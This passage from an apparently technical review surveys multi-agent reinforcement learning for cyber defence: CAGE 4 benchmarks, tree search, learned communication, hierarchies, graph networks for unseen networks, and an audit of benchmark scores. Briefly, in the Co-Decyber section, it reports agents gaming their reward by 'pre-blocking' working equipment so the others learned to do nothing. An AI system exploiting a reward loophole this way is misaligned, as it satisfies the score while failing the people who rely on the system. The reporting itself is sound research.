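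That is roughly what a human defender would do, but the agents did not do it reliably. They often kept analysing machines that the attacker already controlled completely, which gave the attacker time to stop a service. Agents trained independently behaved more consistently at each stage but did not develop effective policies either. The researchers looked for direct reactions to the attacker's moves but found no meaningful or consistent correlation. The patterns also stayed much the same across the different additions and rewards.

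Some of this analysing may be more sensible than it looks, because the researchers sorted the actions by the true state of each machine, which the agents cannot see. If the alert from a break-in has already disappeared, an agent without memory has little reason to think the machine needs a Restore. Even so, Rigoni and colleagues judge that the policies fall short of good security practice and are not ready for real networks.

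### How far the comparison holds

The advantage of PPO over QMIX and MADDPG is less certain than the curves suggest. Rigoni and colleagues tuned the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, only with IPPO. They tried three values of each and then used the best pair, 0.99 and 0.00025. Wiebe and colleagues, whose QMIX agents learned well, had tried learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01, at least 20 times as high. Poor tuning could therefore explain part of QMIX's failure on CAGE 4, but the two studies used different software and scenarios, so the comparison does not prove that a higher rate would have made QMIX succeed. Mavroudis and colleagues also note that QMIX takes a long time to tune.

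The comparison between IPPO and MAPPO is fairer, because the two are so similar that settings chosen for one probably suit the other. They scored almost the same, which makes sense in a network where each agent guards its own zones. But five runs may be too few to detect small differences, because retraining the same defender can shift its score by more than 100 points.

These defenders all did worse than the top contest entries, and their ranking might also not hold among strong defenders. An addition such as memory might help only once agents have learned the basics.

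Rigoni and colleagues think their methods need more tuning and better configurations. They think researchers need a standard library of multi-agent methods, so that they can compare results without each writing their own versions. Researchers also need better ways to extract a learned policy, interpret it and check it against the standards that security teams work to, according to the group. The group also proposes combining simulation with emulation, in which agents act on real software running on virtual machines.

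### Adding tree search to PPO

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps PPO but improves its training with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play chess and Go. Before each move during training, the agent runs 16 short simulations of what might follow.

The agent runs these simulations in a model that it learns along the way. One part condenses past observations into an internal state. Another predicts the next state and reward for a given action, and a third estimates the value of a state and suggests promising actions. Li and colleagues train the model to predict rewards and values, without requiring it to reproduce the network in detail.

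At each point in the search, the agent follows the action a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, P is the probability that the model's suggestion gives it, and c is a constant. N(s) is the number of visits to the state so far, and N(s, a) is the number of those that tried this action. Suppose 12 simulations have tried Analyse and three have tried Restore, with P at one half for each and c at 1.25. The second term is then about 0.19 for Analyse and 0.61 for Restore. The next simulation tries Restore unless the average result for Analyse is at least 0.42 higher.

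If that simulation tries Restore, the final count is 12 for Analyse and 4 for Restore, which gives a training target of 75% Analyse and 25% Restore. The actor learns to match these targets while also optimising PPO's clipped objective. Once trained, it acts without search, so it responds as quickly as an ordinary PPO agent. However, each agent searches only over its own actions. The model represents its teammates' behaviour only implicitly and goes out of date when that behaviour changes.

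Li and colleagues call ACDZero's score a 29.2% improvement on their baseline, a graph-based PPO defender. Measured against the baseline's loss, which is the usual way, it is 22.5%. They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full ACDZero | −150.03 |
| Constant c fixed | −158.91 |
| No added randomness in the search | −162.45 |
| Search, but no imitation of its results | −175.23 |
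| No search | −193.68 |

Some of the 44-point gain that appears to come entirely from search may be due to other differences between ACDZero and KEEP. The last row is probably not a separate measurement of ACDZero without search. Rice and colleagues noticed that its mean and standard deviation are exactly the same as the baseline's, and that the baseline's mean matches KEEP's score on the contest leaderboard to the last digit. Two separately trained teams would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

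Search also takes more computation than Li and colleagues suggest. They say that ACDZero needs 2.5 times as much computation per step as the baseline but converges in 30,000 episodes rather than 40,000, and that total training time is therefore comparable. By those figures, ACDZero uses almost twice as much computation in total.

Another of their baselines suggests that how the network is represented matters more than search. PPO agents that received the network as a fixed list of numbers scored −597.28, about 400 points below KEEP, which also uses PPO but represents the network as a graph. A fixed list ties what an agent learns to particular positions in the list, but CAGE 4 draws a new set of machines for every episode. Rigoni and colleagues also gave their agents the fixed list, which may explain much of the gap between their agents and the top entries.

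A minor choice in the training code can have a large effect. While a KEEP agent is busy with a long action, its training code skips those steps and adds any rewards from them to the agent's next decision. The decision after a five-step Restore therefore gets part of the credit or blame for the Restore. Rice and colleagues compared this version of KEEP with one that treats every step as a decision, in four pairs of training runs. In all four pairs, the version that skips steps was behind after 500 episodes but ahead by 63 to 460 points between 1,000 and 2,000 episodes.

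## Does it help if agents send messages or divide the work?

In most of the teams described so far, each agent guards its own zone. Researchers have tried to improve team performance by letting agents message each other and by giving them different jobs.

A message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. In the one-host example, restoring the host in step 3 was better than doing nothing once the chance of a compromise passed about 18%. If a neighbour's warning raises that chance from 2% to 10%, the agent should still do nothing, but if it raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the agent should restore the host.

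### How agents learn what to send

Agents struggle to invent a language from scratch. The sender's first messages are random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and then the sender gains nothing by sending informative ones.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a remedy called Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL). During training a message can be any number, and the receiver's neural network takes it as an input. When the receiver's prediction turns out wrong, the training algorithm works out how a slightly different message would have changed the error, and adjusts the sender to match:

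∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

Here L is the receiver's error, m is the message and θ stands for the sender's weights. The first factor is how the error changes with the message, and the second is how the message changes with the weights. The sender therefore gets feedback on the message itself, which is much more specific than a change in the team's score. After training, the agents round each message to 0 or 1.

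Network defence agents often manage quite well without messages. In contrast, one of the original tests of communication between agents was a riddle that they cannot solve reliably without it. Prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch, and they win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there.

### DIAL in a simulated network

*Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) adapts DIAL to CybORG. Contractor's master's thesis of the same title (2024) describes the experiments in more detail. The attacker starts among the users' machines and tries to reach a server in the operational subnet. One agent guards each subnet. At each step, the team loses 0.1 points for a user machine that the attacker fully controls, 1 for most other machines and 10 for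 the server.

Contractor trained each team three times and tested it on 128 episodes after each run. One baseline was the same method without messages, and the other was QMIX. In the table, detection means the chance that the simulator flags an exploit.

| Game | DIAL | No messages | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection | −4.9 | −5.3 | −4.2 |
| 50% detection | −8.2 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| 50% detection, restricted actions | −6.4 | −9.5 | −7.1 |
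| The same, plus a Block action | −3.6 | −16.9 | −7.8 |
| The same, plus an ordinary user | −18.4 | Not tested | −32.7 |
| Block action, three subnets, longer episodes | −26.4 | Not tested | −43.4 |
| Block action, half of port scans missed | −68.7 | Not tested | −9.6 |

In the first two games, messages made little difference. The operational agent learned to warn its partner when it saw a port scan, in which an intruder probes a machine for ways in, but the agents stopped doing this later in training. Contractor found that they had learned roughly when an attack was due and could restore machines at about the right time without a warning.

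Contractor then changed the game so that messages would matter. Remove and Restore became available only after a detection, and Analyse only after a detection or a message from another agent. Agents could send a message only when they saw suspicious activity, and the simulator detected every port scan.

With these rules and the Block action, the agents learned a sensible routine. When the operational agent saw a port scan, it sent a 1 and blocked traffic from the user subnet. The user agent then analysed its machines, found the intruder and restored the affected machine. Messages longer than one bit did not improve the score.

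The 13-point gap between DIAL and the team without messages exaggerates the value of communication. The team without messages scored −9.5 before it had the Block action and could have kept that score by never blocking, but it learned to block too often. DIAL's four-point lead over QMIX is a fairer measure, though part of it may come from the new restrictions on the DIAL agents, which needed a reason before using Analyse. The baselines could use Analyse at any time and sometimes wasted it. No baseline combined DIAL's restrictions with a handwritten rule to send a 1 after every port scan, so it is unclear how much the DIAL team gained by learning the message.

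The routine depended heavily on reliable alerts, as the last row shows. When the simulator missed half of the port scans, DIAL's score collapsed, even though Contractor now let the agents send messages at every step. QMIX, which did not depend on these alerts, lost less than two points. The 2025 paper does not include this test.

### Learning whom to tell

In DIAL, people decide which agents can talk to each other, whereas CommFormer learns this together with the agents' policies. It represents the team as a graph whose arrows are one-way message channels. A setting S limits a team of N agents to S × N² channels, so three agents with S = 1/3 get three channels. Each agent also learns how much weight to give the information it receives. CommFormer chooses the agents' actions in sequence, so later agents can take earlier choices into account. This could help with the two-agent link problem,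 because an agent that knows its partner has blocked gets 8 if it blocks too and −12 if it doesn't.

Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026), in *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first compared CommFormer with a DIAL baseline on a network of six machines with two similar agents. CommFormer averaged −6.54 during training and DIAL averaged −7.9. CommFormer also reached a nearly optimal policy almost four times as fast. These averages include the poor early episodes, so they cannot be compared with Contractor's test scores. Popa and colleagues describe the two methods' overall performance as comparable. They do not state how many times they trained each team.

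Popa and colleagues then added a firewall agent that could only block subnets, while the two original agents kept the other actions. The firewall agent could see only which subnets it had already blocked, so it could not time a block well without help. In one logged episode, a subnet agent detected a scan and alerted the firewall agent, which blocked the subnet. Messages made the split workable, but this team averaged −9.18 in training, somewhat worse than the two similar agents, which could each block for themselves. They had no baseline for the new team. Still, many organisations split the work this way, with one team managing the firewall and another looking after the machines.

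In the last scenario, every machine had its own agent. Training became unstable, so Popa and colleagues raised the penalty for needless analysis, lowered the penalty for well-coordinated blocks and tuned the algorithm's settings. The best scores then exceeded the baselines, but training still became unstable in its later stages. In the logs, some agents analysed and restored their machines purely because of information from other agents.

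Message logs are weak evidence that communication accounts for a team's score. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) describes agents whose messages matched their later actions even when the researchers replaced each message with a random one before it arrived. A better test is to scramble a trained team's messages and measure how far its score falls. Neither Popa and colleagues nor Contractor reported such a test.

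### Why messages did little on CAGE 4

Rigoni and colleagues found that hand-designed messages brought no lasting benefit on CAGE 4. Singh and colleagues tried eight-bit messages there and found only a slight improvement, which they attributed to the subnets being largely separate.

This is compatible with the gains from DIAL and CommFormer, because their agents played games in which one agent had the evidence and another could act on it. In CAGE 4, the agent that sees an alert can usually inspect and restore the machine without help, and it can also close a forbidden connection on its own. Phishing lets an attacker appear inside a zone without passing through a neighbouring one, in which case the neighbouring agents have nothing to warn about.

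It is also possible that learned messages are better than hand-designed ones. Researchers would have to compare both in the same scenario to find out, and no one has done this for either DIAL or CommFormer on CAGE 4.

### Lost and forged messages

Relying on messages also makes a team vulnerable to lost or false ones. In Contractor's version of DIAL, a 0 means that the agent sends nothing, so the receiver cannot tell whether a warning was lost or there was nothing to warn about. If a warning is lost and the user agent has detected nothing itself, that agent may not analyse its machines. An intruder who controlled the operational agent could cause the same failure by withholding warnings, or waste the user agent's time by sending constant false ones.

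Repeating a warning helps if losses are independent. With a 30% chance of losing each message, the chance of losing three in a row is 2.7%. But network faults and deliberate jamming tend to come in bursts. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), which tests teams of language models in a game about guarding a perimeter, models these bursts. A working link has a 15% chance of turning bad in each round, and a bad link has a 30% chance of recovering. Bad links lose 90% of messages and working links lose none. The long-run average loss is still 30%, but the chance of losing three messages in a row is about 12%.

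The same game includes a defender that sends false reports about an intruder. Network defence needs similar tests, but neither Contractor nor Popa and colleagues reported any with lost or forged messages. CAGE 4 does not test the effect of lost messages either, because its messages always get through.

Evidence from other fields suggests that forged messages could do serious harm. In the combat games of *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), malicious teammates quickly learned to send damaging messages. A filter trained against them restored cooperation, but training it took much longer with several attackers. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026), Standen, Kim and Szabo study how an attacker could choose which agent's messages to alter, and when. They use the same kind of gradient calculation that DIAL uses for learning.

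### H-MARL: investigate or recover

Work can also be divided within a single agent, and H-MARL, the method of Singh and colleagues, does this. Each of the five blue agents has a top-level policy and a set of sub-policies. At every decision:

1. The agent reads its observation, which Singh and colleagues enriched with signs of compromise.
2. The top-level policy chooses a subtask, either investigating machines or recovering them.
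3. The sub-policy for that subtask picks the action and the machine, for example Analyse or Restore on a particular server.

This makes each choice simpler. A CAGE 4 agent that guards one zone has 82 possible actions, but only 32 of them are Remove or Restore actions on the 16 possible machines. A recovery policy also trains mostly on situations where recovery might make sense, and less on routine steps.

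In H-MARL Expert, the top level is a hand-written rule. The agent recovers machines if there is a sign of compromise in its area, and otherwise it investigates. PPO trains the sub-policies under this rule. H-MARL Meta reuses the trained sub-policies and also learns the top level with PPO.

The learned top level could have reproduced the handwritten rule, so the Expert version's 52-point lead suggests that training did not find it. However, Singh and colleagues found that the rule became unstable when they added a third subtask. With two subtasks, the rule only has to recognise a threat, but with three it must also set priorities.

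Singh and colleagues also measured the share of machines free of intruders and how many recoveries were necessary, and report that their hierarchical approach did best on both measures as well as on score. Some of the gains came from richer observations rather than the hierarchy.

The audit by Rice and colleagues helps explain why H-MARL Expert beats KEEP, which has no such hierarchy. In their paired runs, H-MARL Expert led by about 51 points. About 40 of those came from using Restore less often, which it did without letting the attacker do more damage. Their figures work out to roughly 78 restored machines per episode for KEEP and roughly 37 for H-MARL Expert.

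### HC-MARL: a chain of command

*HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between agents of different rank, as a military command does. The three-level version has one commander, three regional agents and seven agents that each defend a subnet. The two-level version leaves out the regional agents.

Superiors send orders as eight numbers, one priority for each type of action. A subnet agent's neural network gives a weight to each of its 82 actions, and the agent multiplies these weights by its superior's priorities. It then combines the result with handwritten security knowledge, such as the rule to use Remove or Restore immediately when an attacker gains control of a machine. Subordinates send reports as lists of 76 numbers. Another network condenses the reports from any number of subordinates into one list of the same length, so the superior's input is always the same size.

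Qu and colleagues also added small rewards for good defensive work, such as 0.2 points for a successful analysis and 0.5 for first discovering a suspicious process in an agent's area. These bonuses differ from the local rewards that Rigoni and colleagues found made learning much worse. Those rewards only divided up the team's existing losses, whereas the bonuses directly reward actions that people consider useful.

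The new rewards improved average reward by about 30% over H-MARL. The complete two-level and three-level systems also beat H-MARL by about 30%, so the chain of command may have added little. Qu and colleagues describe the test result only as average reward, which may include the bonuses. Rice and colleagues point out that the baseline was also the weaker Meta version of H-MARL.

The two-level system scored about 15 points better than the three-level one, but each result is an average over only ten episodes. If scores vary as much as H-MARL Expert's, whose standard deviation is about 45 points, each average has a standard error of about 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

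### Co-Decyber: defending a truck convoy

Cheah, Stone and colleagues (2024) split up a decision even further in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*. Their system, Co-Decyber, defends a simulated military convoy in which an automated truck follows a human-driven one. Each electronic module in a truck can have its own group of agents, and each agent controls one type of response, such as isolating a module or cutting its power. If a group has several agents, a higher-level agent decides which response to use.

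Cheah and colleagues considered having the agents negotiate as equals, but messages would then arrive one step late, and every agent would have to train with a particular set of partners. With a deciding agent above the others, the researchers can reuse the same low-level agents in different modules.

In the main test, an attacker takes over a module and sends false positions to divert the truck. The navigation system rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so once it has accepted enough false positions, it rejects the true ones. The defenders must isolate the source and then reset the navigation system. They earn five points if the truck arrives on time with its cargo, and fewer if it is late or has lost the cargo.

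A team of one isolation agent and one reset agent saved the truck in most cases. But when the attack came from one of the two GPS modules, the isolation agent disconnected the distance sensor instead, and the team scored zero.

The policies behind these results involve little cooperation. The reset agent resets the navigation system whatever it observes. The isolation agent disconnects the media module even when there is no alert. Neither needs information about the other's actions, because people had already divided the problem into two suitable parts.

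Early in training, the agents also discovered that they could disable a vulnerable module before the attack began, which Cheah and colleagues call pre-blocking. This stopped the attack, so the other agents learned to do nothing. The reward depended on arrivals and cargo but did not penalise the team for switching off working equipment. Cheah and colleagues plan to add a measure of how much of the system stays available.

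### How much of the gain is learned cooperation?

On CAGE 4, most of H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP comes from structure that people supplied. Replacing H-MARL's learned top level with a handwritten rule improves the score by 52 points. H-MARL Meta, which learns when to switch between subtasks, scored only 12 points better than KEEP. That lead is smaller than the differences of up to 15 points that Rice and colleagues saw between two tests of an identical policy.

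The sub-policies still learn useful skills for their assigned jobs, such as choosing which machine to inspect and whether to remove a process or restore the whole machine. But H-MARL's hierarchy is inside each agent, so a better score does not mean that the five agents coordinate better.

The best evidence for learned cooperation comes from DIAL and CommFormer, whose agents acted on information that only a teammate had. This gave DIAL a lead over QMIX of at most about four points in its two-subnet game with the Block action, and 17 points with three subnets and longer episodes. Even in these games, people had decided what each agent could see, which agents could act and what a message would make possible.

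## Can a trained team defend a network it has not seen?

A company's network changes whenever staff connect a laptop or administrators replace a server. If every change meant retraining, a defender would be costly to maintain and often out of date. Whether a policy still works after a change without retraining depends largely on how its input represents the network.

### Why a fixed list fails

A network might have three hosts (a laptop, a server and a database), each with two alert bits and two possible actions. A standard policy takes the alerts as a list of six numbers and gives a probability to each of the six actions. Training adjusts a separate set of weights for each place in the list. Adding a printer increases the list to eight numbers and the choice of actions to eight. The trained policy has no weights for the printer's alerts and no output for inspecting it, so it cannot run on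 the new network.

Designers can reserve empty places for hosts, as CAGE 4 does with its 16 places per subnet. The policy then runs, but its weights for any place that held no host during training are useless. A second problem is that the same place may hold a server in one network and a laptop in the next, so a number there has no consistent meaning (Symes Thompson, Caron and colleagues, 2024, *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*).

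Renumbering the hosts is harder to notice because the policy still runs. If the laptop and the server swap numbers, the policy treats the laptop as it learned to treat the server. King, Bowman and Huang, who developed KEEP, measured the effect in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a policy on the network from the second CAGE contest with the hosts in a fixed order, then shuffled only the order. Its score fell from about −57 to about −1,951, close to the score of about −1,999 for random actions.

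### Passing messages along the connections

A graph neural network does not need each host to have a fixed place in its input. It treats the computer network as a graph, in which hosts and subnets are nodes and the connections between them are edges. Each node starts with a few numbers that describe features such as its alerts and operating system. The policy then updates every node several times, using information from neighbouring nodes. Researchers call this message passing, but the calculation happens inside a single agent and sends nothing over the real network.

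Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, give the general form of the update:

hᵥ′ = UPDATE(hᵥ, AGGREGATE{hᵤ : u is a neighbour of v})

Here hᵥ is the current description of node v. AGGREGATE is an operation such as an average or a maximum, which works for any number of neighbours and ignores their order. UPDATE is a small neural network with the same weights for every node. In the version that KEEP uses, a graph convolutional network, the update is

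hᵥ′ = σ(W × Σ hᵤ / √(dᵤdᵥ) + b)

The sum runs over v and its neighbours, and dᵥ is the number of nodes in that sum. Training determines the values of W and b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A simpler update can show what happens when a network grows. Suppose each host starts with the number 1 if it has an alert and 0 otherwise, and each update adds half the average of its neighbours' numbers. The laptop and the database connect only to the server, and only the laptop has an alert. After one update, the server's number is 0.25 and the database's is still 0, because information moves one connection per update. After the second update, the database's number is 0.125.

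The policy then picks a host to analyse, with probability proportional to eˢ, where the score s is 3 times the host's number. The table compares the original network with one that has a printer attached to the server.

| Host | Number, three hosts | Chance of Analyse | Number, four hosts | Chance of Analyse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (alert) | 1.125 | 83% | 1.083 | 83% |
| Server | 0.5 | 13% | 0.333 | 9% |
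| Database | 0.125 | 4% | 0.083 | 4% |
| Printer | – | – | 0.083 | 4% |

The policy needs no new weights for the printer because it applies the same two steps to every host. Listing the hosts in another order would not change these numbers. With several actions, the policy gives each host one score per action and chooses among all host-action pairs.

Information travels at most two connections in two updates. King and colleagues therefore added a summary of the whole network, which can be used in scoring every host, so that an agent can compare distant hosts with nearby ones. The summary gives more weight to hosts that proved informative in training. They combine the hosts by an average or a maximum, because a sum would grow with the size of the network and could reach values that never occurred in training.

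### How KEEP represents a network

KEEP's graph has nodes for files and open ports as well as hosts and subnets. A host's features include its operating system and whether it is a server or a user machine. A file's features include its type, its permissions and whether it has a valid signature.

Actions change the graph. When Analyse finds files on a host, it adds nodes for them. Restore removes the host's links to its open ports, and blocking traffic deletes the edge between two subnets. The policy scores a block by combining the descriptions of the two subnets instead of using the description of a single host.

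The mission phase goes into the network summary, and messages from teammates become features of the subnets they describe. KEEP's agents use two bits per subnet. One indicates whether any host there is compromised, and the other indicates that a message was sent, so a receiver can tell a report of no compromise from no message. Contractor's DIAL agents could not make that distinction.

King and colleagues first tested the method in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which each host has a vulnerability score and is either compromised or clean. They trained each policy on one random network and then tested it, without retraining, on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never held a host.

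| Policy | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph, then a fixed list of hosts | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph without network summary | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph with network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The second row shows that a graph does not help if the policy then puts the hosts in a fixed order. The graph policies did best after training on the largest network, perhaps because it gave them more varied situations to learn from. They also ran on networks of other sizes. The version with the summary kept nearly perfect scores up to 50 hosts, but the version without it did better on much larger networks.

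On the second CAGE contest's network, the flexible policies lost little performance. The version with a summary scored −60.1 on the original network, against −57.3 for the policy with a fixed order and −54.6 for the contest winner. Shuffling the hosts changed the graph policies' scores by less than 2%. Adding or removing one host also had little effect, except that the version without a summary did worse when an enterprise server was removed, because it rarely defended the user subnet. Both versions did poorly when the researchers added eight user machines, which nearly doubled the number of targets.

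All five of KEEP's CAGE 4 policies have a summary. King and colleagues report that the organisers blamed the random layouts for the weaker results of most other learned entries. Graph-based PPO scored about 404 points higher than PPO with a fixed list, which fits that explanation.

KEEP may have generalised further than its developers claimed. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's released training code uses a single network layout throughout a run. If the contest policy was trained with the same code, nearly all the layouts in its evaluation were new to it. Training on more layouts would probably still help, since a version retrained with fresh layouts scored 70 points higher in the only pair of runs that compared the two methods.

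### One policy for every zone

KEEP's agents learned separately, but those guarding similar zones developed similar strategies, which suggests they could have shared a policy. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) tries this with TERLA, a set of additions to an ordinary PPO agent.

TERLA also starts from a graph, but it condenses the graph into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. An ordinary PPO policy then picks one of five instructions:

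- do nothing;
- analyse the least compromised host;
- remove the intruder from the most compromised host;
- restore the most compromised host;
- put a decoy on the most compromised host.

A handwritten rule picks the host, ranking those with both process and connection alerts as most compromised, then those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert. The policy therefore has five choices on a network of any size, but it cannot learn which host matters most. If two hosts have the same alerts, the rule picks the one listed first, so renumbering can still change the target.

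TERLA agents cannot block traffic and do not exchange messages. During training, each agent received a reward based on the intruders and failing services in its own area. It also received a new observation only after its current action had finished. Dudman and Bull made the same two changes to an ordinary PPO team to check that the changes did not explain the results. Every team played 100 episodes with the normal CAGE 4 scoring.

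| Defender | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| PPO with both training changes | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| PPO | −2,825 |
| TERLA, separate policies | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one shared policy | −2,048 |

Separate TERLA policies scored about the same as ordinary PPO, with a 52-point gap that is well within chance variation here. They acted on only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for PPO. The shared policy scored clearly better than either. It learned from the experience of all five agents, including the one at headquarters, which has room for three times as many hosts as the others.

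The results show that one policy can work in areas of different sizes, but not that it can defend a new network, because the shared policy had trained in all five areas. It also lost about ten times as many points as KEEP, partly because it could not use the low-penalty traffic blocks that help so much in CAGE 4.

### Attention without connections

Symes Thompson and colleagues reached a similar kind of flexibility without telling the policy which hosts connect. Their policy uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It computes a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ for hosts i and j, which are short lists of numbers, and scores how relevant host j is to host i as

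(qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The policy turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then updates host i with a weighted average over all hosts. As in a graph network, the number and order of hosts make no difference to the calculation.

The researchers trained policies in Yawning Titan with a new random network in every episode. PPO with a fixed list struggled with this, though it learned well when the network stayed the same. They then tested each Transformer policy on 1,000 random networks of each size, with a maximum possible score of 100.

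| Trained on | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 hosts | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 hosts | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

On average, the policy trained on ten hosts did as well on 40-host networks as the policy trained on 40 hosts. However, the averages don't show a rare failure, in which the policy trained on 40 hosts scored only 16 on one of the ten-host networks, whereas the policy trained on ten hosts never scored below 91.

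Scores also rise with network size because the attacker targets one host per step, while the score depends on the share of hosts it holds. This effect has little to do with skill. A score of 93.8 on ten hosts means the attacker held about 0.6 hosts on average, and 97.6 on 40 hosts means it held about one.

Generalising is easy in Yawning Titan because the defender sees exactly which hosts are compromised and the Restore action carries no penalty in this version. A one-line rule to restore any compromised host would probably also do well on networks of every size. Symes Thompson and colleagues say the result needs checking in more complex simulators and on other kinds of network.

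The earlier experiment by Nyberg and Johnson was harder, with noisier information and a penalty for Restore. They trained message-passing policies on a 13-host version of the network from the second CAGE contest and tested them on versions with 10 to 16 hosts. The best policy's summed score averaged −113, compared with −78 for ordinary policies trained separately for each version and −2,104 for untrained policies. Each ordinary policy took about four minutes to train, while the message-passing policy took 40. On a network this small, a message-passing policy therefore saves training time only if it replaces more than ten ordinary ones.

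Nyberg and Johnson (2025) later built a more general framework for such policies in *Vejde* and tested it on eight kinds of decision problem. Its scores on unseen cases were on average close to those of policies trained for each case.

### How new were the unseen networks?

CAGE 4 can generate almost 600 billion combinations of zone sizes (48⁷), since each of the seven defended zones has 48 possible mixes of servers and user machines. The services vary too. But every network has the same zones, the same permitted connections in each phase and an attacker that starts at the contractor. An agent can learn that an intruder in Restricted Zone A is likely to move to Operational Zone A, which remains true in every test. Good scores therefore show that a team can adapt within one family of networks.

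The other tests also stay within one family of networks. King and colleagues drew their Yawning Titan training and test networks from the same random generator. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) removed machines at random from a network of 37 virtual machines. The removals had no significant effect on any defender's score, but only three machines could be removed, and none was on the route set for the more focused attacker.

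Graph policies can handle more nodes, but not necessarily new kinds of node. A new network might contain industrial controllers, or a detector whose alerts mean something different from those in training, and the trained weights would not suit either. Nyberg and Johnson acknowledge that their method assumes hosts keep the same properties and relationships.

A team also has a problem if the new network is divided differently. KEEP has five policies, each trained for its own area, so none would be trained for a sixth. Its messages use two bits per subnet and would run out of space if one agent guarded more than four subnets. TERLA's shared policy could guard a sixth area too, though nobody has tested how well.

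### What a test on an unrelated network would need

Hicks and colleagues advise developers to specify early what is uncertain about the target network, including its layout, its hosts' behaviour and its attackers. These uncertainties determine how widely a policy has to generalise. A test on an unrelated network should use zones, permitted connections and services chosen by people who had no part in the training simulator. The developers would have to fix the policy, and the translation of alerts and actions into its format, before they saw the network. They would need to repeat the test on several such networks and report the worst result as well as the average, because a policy can fail badly on a single network.

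Researchers also need to know why a policy fails, which is easier to determine when only one feature of the network changes. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), which studies attackers rather than defenders, notes that many earlier studies vary connections or host counts without always isolating a single change. Its own test changes only machine addresses. For defenders, *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) provides a generator for CybORG that systematically varies subnet sizes. Researchers could start with changes like these, then move the zones or rewrite the permitted connections.

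Raw scores from different networks are not comparable, because a defender can lose more points on a larger network. Each test network therefore needs its own reference scores from doing nothing, from a simple rule-based defender and from a specialist policy trained on that network. The choice of reference affects how good a result looks. In Nyberg and Johnson's experiment, the best graph policy closed 98% of the gap in score between the untrained policies and the specialists, but still lost 45% more points than the specialists.

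A single score can also hide which abilities carried over to the new network. *ARENA* (2026), a proposed design for such tests, would measure detection, response, resource use and compliance with policy separately. A defender might recognise an intrusion on the new network but respond by taking a machine offline to restore it when the organisation needs that machine running.

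## What does a benchmark score measure?

Most of the comparisons so far use mean CAGE 4 scores, and many of the gaps between defenders are 2 to 60 points. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of where such scores come from. They wanted to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, but first had to work out what the benchmark was measuring.

### Rerunning the two reference defenders

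Rice and colleagues ran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert in containers, which are sealed software environments with fixed versions of every library. They tested each defender four times on 100 episodes, using different random seeds each time. A seed is a number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws, so two runs with the same seeds give identical results.

| Defender | Published score | Mean of the reruns | 95% interval |
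|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores fall inside the intervals, so other researchers can reproduce them. But each interval is about 20 points wide.

The audit also needed a record of what happened inside each episode. The contest's own evaluation script saves the agents' actions and observations, but not the reward at each step or which machines the attacker had compromised. TTCP put only the mean score on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues wrote a recorder that logs each blue agent's executed action and the reward at every step. It also logs either the number of compromised machines or, in some of the KEEP runs, which machines were compromised.

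In a direct comparison on the same 100 environment seeds, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert scored −136.43, a gap of 50.89 points. The means in the table are 60 points apart because they come from different random draws.

### Paying for orders that never run

The simulator doesn't enforce CAGE 4's rule that an agent must wait for one action to finish before starting another. If an agent sends an order while it is busy, the simulator drops the order without an error message and records a Sleep. If the order was a Restore, the team still loses a point.

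Suppose an agent sends a Restore on five steps in a row. The first one takes all five steps, so the simulator drops the other four, and the team loses five points for restoring one machine.

An agent cannot easily learn to avoid this, because the observation described in the contest's documentation doesn't show whether the agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem by reading a busy flag elsewhere in the simulator's output and sending no real orders while it is set. Rice and colleagues turned off these checks to measure their effect.

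| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores sent to busy agents, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert's agents carried out identical actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. The network was therefore equally well defended, yet the team lost more than twice as many points. Without their checks, the two defenders would be only 4.49 points apart.

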